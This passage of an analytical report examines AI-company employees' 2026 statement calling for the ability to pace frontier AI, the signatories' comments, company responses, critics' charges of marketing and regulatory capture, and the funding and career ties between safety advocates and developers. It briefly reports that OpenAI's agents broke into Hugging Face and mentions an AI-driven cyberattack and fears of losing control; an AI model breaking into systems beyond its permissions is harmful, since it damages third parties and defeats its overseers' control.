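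El Patagónico found nobody from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute had also found nobody from xAI on its superintelligence statement. These results suggest that something about the company keeps its staff off such lists, which could be fear, indifference or a lack of friends among the organisers. The reason is not obviously opposition from the top, since Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Elon Musk had recently endorsed a proposal for an international body to set standards for new models.

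### From chief scientists to recruiters

The organisers put the best-known names first, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. Eight of the first 20 are from Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and four other co-founders. OpenAI and Google have four each, Meta has three and the start-up Thinking Machines has one. Meta has 15 per cent of the first 20 names but only about 5 per cent of all signatures, so the top of the list makes support look more evenly spread among companies than it was.

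Signatories further down the list include software engineers, security specialists, product managers, recruiters, account executives, a labour economist, a lawyer and a content producer. They can't all be sorted by role, because many give no title and many others are listed as "Member of Technical Staff". A recruiter's signature is weaker evidence about the dangers of automated research than a researcher's, although recruiters may know better than outsiders what their colleagues talk about.

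Many signatories work on safety, but some work on making models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, still leads pretraining at Anthropic. In his comment he wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had greatly sped up the team's progress. He didn't know where the trend would stop. His comment is useful evidence because he was describing what he sees at work.

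David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn and criticised its safety culture, also signed. So did Dean Ball, who attacked the superintelligence statement of October 2025 and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent, and that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, because he had objected to a ban and a global body to enforce it, and the new statement includes neither.

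### How alarmed the signatories were

Seventy people had added public comments in a personal capacity by the end of the first day. They do not agree with one another.

Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, wrote that companies were trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. She called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, also at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

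Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but called the option to slow down a "no-brainer". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, described deliberate pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed and could do harm if governments designed it badly. She signed because she didn't want anyone to invent it during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google gave much the same reason.

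Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and that "they don't want a pause". This is true of Song and Hadfield, but apparently not of Clyde. All three can want the tools to exist, so their signatures don't show who wants a pause.

An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that politicians often suspect the companies' claims are marketing, while people inside argue over whether AI will advance beyond their control in two years or in four. If that is accurate, the range of opinion inside Anthropic is narrower and more alarming than the official text suggests. But only about 6 per cent of signatories commented, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so.

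### How the four companies responded

The two endorsements differed in urgency. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute, along with other developers and the open-source community, to work led by the US government. Anthropic referred to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves and, in its comment to Gold, mentioned the ability to slow development "so society can prepare".

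Sam Altman was less guarded than OpenAI had been in its statement. The day after the launch, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. He also said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

Google did not immediately respond to Gold, but its silence probably did not mean it disagreed. Although Demis Hassabis is not among the names at the top of the list, he had just proposed the international standards body that Musk, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed. The Next Web reports that he wanted a body to review models before release. One of his staff wrote in her comment that he had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

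Meta declined to comment, but on the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Zhao had written that society might not be ready for AI's progress and that it would bring unprecedented risks. He and the other signatories at Meta therefore came closer to contradicting their chief executive than anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI did.

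### The critics

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories reply that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each is still better off racing, because it takes the lead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival continues. So both race. An agreement that both can verify would let them slow down together.

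The dilemma explains why companies are reluctant to stop, but Sinofsky is right that they still can. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, so a company can evidently stop for a while when it is worried enough. A company with a comfortable lead could also slow down a little without losing it. The signatories' case is stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one.

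The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but the signatories do not propose one. Several signatories share his worry. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the American companies might coordinate fairly easily and that a race with China was the much larger danger. But Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate on safety. Neither the signatories nor Catalini can know whether China would accept inspections until somebody proposes them.

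Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its established firms. Requiring an expensive licence to train large models would protect those firms, but limiting the most advanced models would hold the leaders back while everyone else caught up. The statement is compatible with either policy, so the suspicion is reasonable even if the signatories are sincere.

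Some signatories had similar doubts. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such a powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that if rules covered only released models, companies could keep developing their most advanced systems in private, which would slow the public's access to AI but not its development.

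A government that slowed AI development would also risk a fall in share prices, because about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. The signatories don't discuss this risk, although many of them presumably own shares in their employers.

### What remains of an employee appeal

In a comment on thezvi's article, one reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him. *Pacing the Frontier* put little pressure on management at Anthropic or OpenAI because their leaders already agreed with it, and OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The reader also doubted that it would influence the government, and compared it to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such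 letters are very useful to officials who don't know which problems matter and need credible support before they act.

Both had a point, because the employers' endorsement makes the statement weaker as a protest but stronger as lobbying. A government is more likely to listen to two of the companies it would have to regulate than to their engineers alone. But an Anthropic employee who signed took no visible risk, so that signature is much weaker evidence of courage or conviction than the signatures of the 37 people who contradicted their employers over SB 1047 in 2024.

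The 253 signatories from Google and Meta, just over a fifth of the first day's list, had no such backing. But neither company had opposed the request, so even these signatories took a smaller risk than the SB 1047 group.

The employees' comments are also theirs alone, since a company's endorsement of the shared text does not cover them. No company endorsed Carroll's reference to a possible indefinite ban or Edwards-Appell's description of the industry as suicidal. The comments also contain the signatories' most direct criticism of their employers. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

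thezvi urged more employees to sign and keep organising soon, because he expects them to lose influence over time. If AI systems do more of the research, a company will need its researchers less and have less reason to fear that they will leave.

The request also allowed company leaders to wait for someone else to act. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. In September, the sponsors of three state laws made a similar request in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), calling on the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. Signatories from Google and OpenAI noted that competition law might obstruct such coordination. Regulators usually object when rivals agree to produce less.

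Members of Congress used the statement to support plans that went further than it did. Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory rules, and Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, linked it to his proposed "kill-switch" bill. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) objected to leaving the decision to companies or governments and proposed a citizens' assembly independent of both. The statement was compatible with all of these ideas because its signatories had not said who should decide.

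### The joint paper of September 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could not sign *Pacing the Frontier* because neither worked for an AI company. In September 2026, they and employees of AI companies wrote a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had both signed the July statement.

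The agreement of 22 carefully chosen co-authors doesn't show how common their opinion is, and Pachocki and Clark had the same financial interests as in July. But co-authors normally take responsibility for a whole argument, while people who sign a short statement may agree with it for different reasons. Readers can also check a paper's reasoning without first deciding whether they trust its co-authors.

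## Careers, money and board seats that connect advocates and developers

Company employees and outside scientists wrote the September 2026 paper together. People who warn about advanced AI and people who build it have shared donors, employers and, in one case, a house since before some of the companies existed. A signatory's listed employer shows only some of these connections.

### How the companies grew out of the worry

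Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the connection back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI more capable than any human. MIRI's staff then realised that such a system might wipe people out, and from 2005 they worked on preventing that. Yudkowsky, one of the fiercest opponents of the AI companies, later introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, which was the first of the AI companies.

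In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that December he co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. With several colleagues they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped make the subject respectable at universities. After 2020 Amodei left to start Anthropic, and Christiano to start a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

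In January 2015, DeepMind's three founders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calling for research to keep AI beneficial. In 2017, Hassabis and Altman endorsed FLI's Asilomar principles, including the principle that catastrophic or existential risks from AI need planning in proportion to their expected impact.

These dates make it unlikely that the founders invented the fear to sell a product, since most of them voiced it before they had a product to sell, though they may have found the fear useful later. Campos runs a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, so his and Schiff's history comes partly from inside the field. They also report the criticism that AI safety is close to a monoculture because so many of its members learned their ideas from the same few people and the same website, LessWrong.

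### Where the 2023 signatories work now

Of the 689 people on the Center for AI Safety list, 44 appear by name on akrolsmir's copy of the July 2026 list, and 13 of those 44 have a new employer. Others from the first list may be among the 267 people who signed anonymously in July. The lists were matched by name alone, so two people who share a name could be mistaken for one.

| Employer of the 44 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
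|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 21 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 19 |
| OpenAI, including its foundation | 10 | 6 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines | 0 | 1 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic gained nine people: four from OpenAI, four from DeepMind, and Joseph Carlsmith from the foundation Open Philanthropy. None of the 44 left Anthropic. But almost half of the July signatories worked there, so the list was more likely to include someone who had moved to Anthropic than someone who had moved to Google.

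Carlsmith is one of three who joined a developer from outside the industry, along with the former Berkeley professors Anca Dragan and Dawn Song. Dragan is responsible for AI safety and alignment at Google, so her job is to reduce the risks described in the extinction statement. Song's title at Meta covers AI research in general, which may include making models more capable.

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024, when he resigned, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines about six months later, so a comparison of the two lists does not show his time at Anthropic.

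Some of the people who criticised OpenAI in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 went from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike did. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the letter as former OpenAI employees, and both appear on the July 2026 list as Anthropic staff. Working for another developer is consistent with their criticism, because they had objected to how companies treated employees who raise concerns, not to building AI. Some well-known departures in protest were therefore moves from one frontier developer to its main rival.

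The July list can't include people who left the industry, such as Geoffrey Irving, Rosie Campbell and Daniel Kokotajlo, because only employees could sign.

Nobody has published a full account of the 689 signatories' later careers. The next table adjusts the original count for 14 publicly known moves, including that of Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when he signed and joined Anthropic in 2025. The table counts Christiano's new seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit as a position in the company.

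| Step | People | Total at frontier developers | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts as printed | | 113 | 16.4% |
| Add those who joined a developer or its board | Carlsmith, Christiano, Dragan, Karnofsky, Singhal, Song | 119 | 17.3% |
| Remove those who left for newer AI companies | Murati, Schulman, Sutskever | 116 | 16.8% |
| Remove other leavers | Campbell, Irving, Kokotajlo, Kumar, Wainwright | 111 | 16.1% |

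The total barely changes, because arrivals and departures nearly cancel out. A full survey would find more of both. The total also depends on what counts as leaving. If Thinking Machines counts as a frontier developer, Mira Murati and Schulman stay in the count and the total is 113 again. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to found another AI developer, whose only declared aim is to build a safe superintelligence.

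Updating the list is more useful for judging individuals than for correcting the total. Dragan and Song are listed near the top as Berkeley professors, which makes them look like independent academics. They were independent when they signed, and their signatures are evidence of what they thought then, but they are no longer outside voices.

### Seats on boards and trusts

Christiano signed the extinction statement as director of the Alignment Research Center. In September 2023 Anthropic named him as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. He left the trust in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation.

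According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a full member only of the non-profit's board and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he joined both boards, but the Foundation is the better source on its own appointments. He also joined the Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices at the company too, so he may have more influence than an observer normally would.

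Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because such people know the regulators and how they think. But an official who joins a board can also bring the government's concerns to the company. Christiano publicly criticised OpenAI the week it appointed him, and Ghaffary quotes him as fearing an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

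Neil Buddy Shah was also among the first members of Anthropic's trust. The extinction statement lists him as head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a medical charity. The trust's membership became public four months after he signed. He is an outsider under the counting rules, and he probably was one in May 2023, but readers can't tell from the list.

### Who paid whom

The main donors and investors signed the statements too, or employed people who did.

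| Year | Payment | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk to FLI | $10 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin to FLI, in cryptocurrency | $665 million |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others into Anthropic | $124 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety | $9 million |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky began its programme on AI risk in 2016. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to the field, according to Campos and Schiff, who call it the main funder. It supported MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, university research, conferences and training for young researchers. Many of the non-profit signatories in 2023 therefore depended, directly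 or indirectly, on one donor.

That donor, Moskovitz, also owned part of Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement. Moskovitz signed it too, as did five of Open Philanthropy's staff, and his foundation had given money to the organisation that published it.

These ties are all public, but they don't prove that anybody signed to please a funder. Proving influence would take more specific evidence, such as a message from a donor asking a grantee to sign, or a draft that changed after a donor complained. The simpler explanation is that donors worried about AI give money to people who share the worry, and then both sign. In that case, the money helped people build careers around opinions they already held, and fewer would probably have done so without it.

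### The dispute over the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of a safety funder paying a developer. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The foundation disclosed at the time that Amodei and Christiano, then at OpenAI, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president.

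Critics within the safety movement say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, so the grant made almost no difference to how fast AI developed. They add that it gave Open Philanthropy some say in how OpenAI handled safety. Campos and Schiff set out both arguments without choosing between them.

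The defenders are a little too confident about the early years. Musk and the other founding donors promised $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If those figures are right, Open Philanthropy provided roughly a fifth of the donations. Its grant hardly mattered financially after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Karnofsky's influence on the board is harder to judge, because directors rarely publish what they persuaded a company not to do.

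Other advocates have had the same doubts about their own work. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the movement, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme did more good than harm. It feared, among other things, that it had helped to speed up AI. People in the movement have never agreed on whether OpenAI and Anthropic make the world safer than it would be without them.

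### Investors and advisers the count leaves out

The Center for AI Safety lists Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype and Moskovitz as head of the software company Asana. Neither entry mentions Anthropic, although Tallinn led its first large funding round and Moskovitz took part. The form had fields for title and affiliation but not for shareholdings, so the omissions are not their fault. But a count based on listed affiliations classes these two people, who have a large financial stake in a frontier developer, as outsiders and a junior engineer at DeepMind as an insider.

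Adding both men would raise the total only from 113 to 115. Others on the list may also own shares in AI companies, since it includes several venture capitalists and many people who work in technology. A complete count isn't possible from public records.

Tallinn co-founded FLI and signed its letter calling for a pause, which would have restricted Anthropic too. An investor who cared only about returns would have had little reason to sign. Tallinn and Moskovitz also give a great deal of money to AI safety, so they can give more when Anthropic's value rises. Funding AI safety is a better use of the profits than most, but it leaves advocates with an interest in a developer's success.

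FLI's links to industry money are weaker than its early history suggests. Musk's $10 million was far more than FLI had before, but Buterin, who founded the Ethereum blockchain and does not run an AI company, later gave about 66 times as much. Buterin also signed the extinction statement.

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, became a safety adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023 and to the data company Scale AI in 2024. To avoid a conflict of interest, he took a salary of one dollar from each and no shares in xAI. He also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security firm, but gave up his shares in 2024 after critics pointed out that it might profit from SB 1047, the California bill that his organisation's political arm was sponsoring. Even without a significant financial stake, an adviser may be reluctant to criticise a company that listens to him.

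Money has recently started to flow the other way, from a developer into work on AI's risks. OpenAI restructured in the autumn of 2025 and gave its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the company's shares. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described how the Foundation was beginning to spend these resources. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed in both 2023 and 2026, now leads the Foundation's work to make society more resilient to AI. If the Foundation becomes a major funder of safety research, some of the people who check OpenAI's work will depend on grants that grow with OpenAI's share price.

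### Professors with company posts or company money

Five professors on the 2023 list also reported a post at a frontier developer. Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse named Anthropic, while Elad Hazan of Princeton, David Silver of University College London and Karl Tuyls of Liverpool and Leuven named Google DeepMind. By July 2026, Bowman reported only Anthropic. All five chose to report both posts, and this count would miss professors who left out a small consultancy or a research grant.

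Studies of the wider field suggest that such ties are common. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared big technology companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's, and argued that both industries use funding to look responsible and to find receptive researchers. Of the computer science professors they examined at leading universities, the large majority had at some point received money from a big technology company or worked for one, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which reprints their results.

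Most of that money has nothing to do with extinction risk. "At some point" also covers a student internship or a small award from long ago, which is a much weaker tie than a current salary. A professor who once had a summer job at Google would count, but few people would expect that job to determine the professor's views on superintelligence.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses a narrower measure and reports a much lower figure. It covers the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4 per cent of the papers in 2016, 11 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did. The true company share must be higher, because authors sometimes leave out funders and company employees don't usually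 list their salaries as funding. The data also end before any of the six statements appeared.

Company-funded papers in the study's sample were three times as likely to be highly cited as papers with other funding. Company funding may pay for better computers and bring more attention, or companies may pick researchers who are already successful. The study can't separate these explanations.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) runs into the same problem in another field. About half of the papers it examined had ties to the industry, and probably only one in five were independent once reviewers' and editors' ties were counted too. Research topics also appeared skewed. But the study could not tell whether the ties changed what scientists worked on or whether companies supported scientists whose interests already suited them. The second explanation is at least as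 plausible for AI safety, since companies such as Anthropic deliberately recruit people who are worried about AI.

Critics of the extinction warnings also have ties to companies. VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* reports that FAccT, the main conference for research on AI's present harms, had taken money from big technology companies every year. The *Pitfalls* paper also objects to an article by 17 prominent academics on how governments should use evidence when regulating AI. Five of the 17, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had business interests that they did not disclose. Industry ties therefore don't reliably predict which side somebody takes.

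### Who writes papers with whom

If safety researchers at companies, universities and non-profits constantly worked together, their signatures would be less independent than readers might assume from their employers. Co-authorship studies can partly test whether they do by linking each pair of researchers who have written a paper together.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares the number of joint papers by university and company researchers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. The ratio of actual to expected papers was typically between 0.33 and 0.47, after correcting for papers whose authors had no clear affiliation, so the two groups write together less than half as often as chance would predict. The study covers AI preprints in general, and safety researchers may have different collaboration patterns.

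*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI safety and reliability from five companies with that from six American universities, using 1,178 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025.

The companies published 383 of the papers and the universities 795. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities, so academics who never work with a company still build on its research.

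Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer company researchers away from awkward subjects. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine, finance and persuasion, but the universities' share was just 6 per cent. If profit were the main reason for the neglect, academics should have studied these uses much more. They may have lacked data on how people use the products, which the companies keep to themselves, or they may have followed the companies' lead in choosing what to study.

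A third study shows that safety researchers form a fairly closed group. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, a field more concerned with bias and other present harms. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords and did not compare employers, so the study doesn't show how close company researchers are to academics. But it suggests that a safety researcher at a university hears more from other safety researchers than from the colleagues most likely to disagree.

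Co-authorship also misses many ties between advocates and developers. Donors aren't normally listed as authors. A training programme may pair a student with a mentor at a company, but the student's paper may list only a university. Counting joint papers also wouldn't show that the head of a foundation shared a house with two researchers at a company the foundation funded. Low co-authorship between companies and universities is therefore weak evidence that their signatories formed their opinions independently.

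## Does working for a developer make a warning less credible?

About one in six people who signed the extinction statement worked for a frontier developer or sat on its board, and only people at AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Critics have accused these signatories of advertising their products, seeking rules that hurt smaller rivals, and drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Many people also ask why anyone who believed such a warning would keep building AI.

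These complaints mix up three qualities of a warning. A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, accurate if the danger is real, and independent if the speaker would have reached the same opinion without the salary, shares and colleagues. Whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Dario Amodei believes what he writes, but doesn't trust him as a guide to regulation because all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks they are wrong about the machines. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers call a regular pattern in its output a goal, then treat that goal as a real cause that could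 produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

Proving that Coxon is sincere would not answer Seymour's argument. One could reply that a system can do harm whether or not it has goals in Seymour's sense, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But that attack doesn't show that a future system would try to get rid of people, so Seymour's doubt about extinction remains.

### The warning as an advertisement

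In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Sam Altman's position. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes the same argument: "The paranoia is the marketing." Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called the extinction statement a "reverse marketing campaign" for products powerful enough to end the world. He also objected that the comparison with pandemics made the danger look natural, when the companies create it by choice. Griffin thought the warning was very convenient for the people making it, but he did not think it was false.

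Coxon insisted in September 2026 that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning about a real risk can still work as an advertisement, even if the speaker doesn't intend it. Customers will assume that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can also handle their email. He is probably right, but this doesn't help anyone judge a warning, because people who sincerely think AI is dangerous have to describe it as powerful, and that has the same advertising effect whether they are right or wrong.

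The claim that people warn in order to advertise is easier to test. Most founders of the AI companies voiced their fears before they had a product, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on the risks to 2016. But they did need money. According to HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg talked openly about the existential threat when they asked investors such as Peter Thiel to fund DeepMind, and they got the money. Thiel was already paying for research on that threat, so they may have been discussing a worry they shared with him, or telling him what he wanted to hear. Either way, talking about the threat may have helped them raise money long before it could help sell a chatbot.

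Most people on the 2023 list had no AI product to sell, and academic AI scientists outnumbered people from frontier developers. Stuart Russell, a prominent academic, was still accusing technology executives of recklessness in February 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). An essay in Undark extends the marketing charge to academics, because scientists whose field could end human existence seem important and may attract donations. That is a fair point, but professors gain much less from such marketing than a chief executive raising billions. Warning of extinction is also a risky way to promote a field, since frightened voters may want to shut it down.

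Warning of extinction does not seem to be good business for every large technology company. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and nobody from Nvidia, Amazon or Apple is on the list. Commercial interest can even favour silence. Cade Metz recounts in his book *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. But Meta already had a profitable business that regulation could damage. Warnings may still have helped OpenAI and Anthropic commercially, because they needed investors to believe that AI would become enormously powerful.

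Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks fill 93 of its 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found more ordinary risks listed too, such as damage to Amodei's reputation. The length of the list reveals little, because American companies must disclose their risks and often do so at length. Still, the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, listed its risks in only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

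The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that Anthropic's share-sale filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down quite a lot. A company that thought talk of extinction attracted investors would have emphasised it more. But Boston 25 News notes that Anthropic also presents the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers. Anthropic therefore does use the danger to sell itself, but in a mild form that makes a careful company look necessary without scaring off shareholders.

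### Rules that hurt smaller rivals

Regulation often costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but all of it for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. An established company may therefore welcome a rule even if complying with it is expensive.

The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Alex Kantrowitz, whom the Los Angeles Times quoted in 2023, saw a more recent precedent in social media, where companies such as Facebook asked for regulation and then took part when politicians wrote the laws.

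In the autumn of 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to get laws against open-source AI, which they would rather not compete with, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Futurism reported that Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. According to The Decoder, LeCun later made a similar accusation against Anthropic, after the company reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI and a US senator called for tougher rules.

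Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. LeCun answered that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models. LeCun thereby conceded that Hinton was sincere and had no company to protect, but his answer leaves open the possibility that dishonest lobbyists benefit from sincere warnings. Hinton's reply is a good defence of his own motives, but it does not defend Sam Altman, who still runs an AI company.

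The critics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which releases models that outsiders can download, and strict rules on such models would have hurt it. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) describes technology leaders lobbying hard for rules that favour them but disagreeing about what those rules should be. Joe Lonsdale is a more surprising critic because he has invested in Anthropic. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic was promoting could create an oligopoly. As a shareholder he would profit from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, which makes his criticism more credible than a rival's. But he also co-founded the software company Palantir, and the rules might hurt his other investments.

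The 22-word extinction statement proposes no rules, so readers can't tell from its text whether the signatories wanted to burden their rivals. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the complaint that the statement asked policymakers to reduce risk instead of asking for a pause, while OpenAI was funding its own projects on AI governance. The companies' later lobbying is better evidence of their intentions than the statement is.

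In autumn 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as calling this regulatory capture. Sacks argued that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. That is a reason for some rules on small models, but it doesn't justify imposing the same costs for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

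Evaluators can also have ties to the developers they assess. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Karpf expects evaluators who have desks at Anthropic but earn a fraction of its salaries to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Banks also have resident supervisors, but the government requires them and can fine the banks.

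Karpf wrote this in September, when Amodei had committed Anthropic to the evaluators voluntarily. In November Amodei asked Congress to make them compulsory and to let the government block training and releases. This addresses part of Karpf's objection, although who pays the evaluators is still undecided. The government would also have this power over Anthropic, which a company interested only in hurting its rivals probably wouldn't want.

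### Attention taken from present harms

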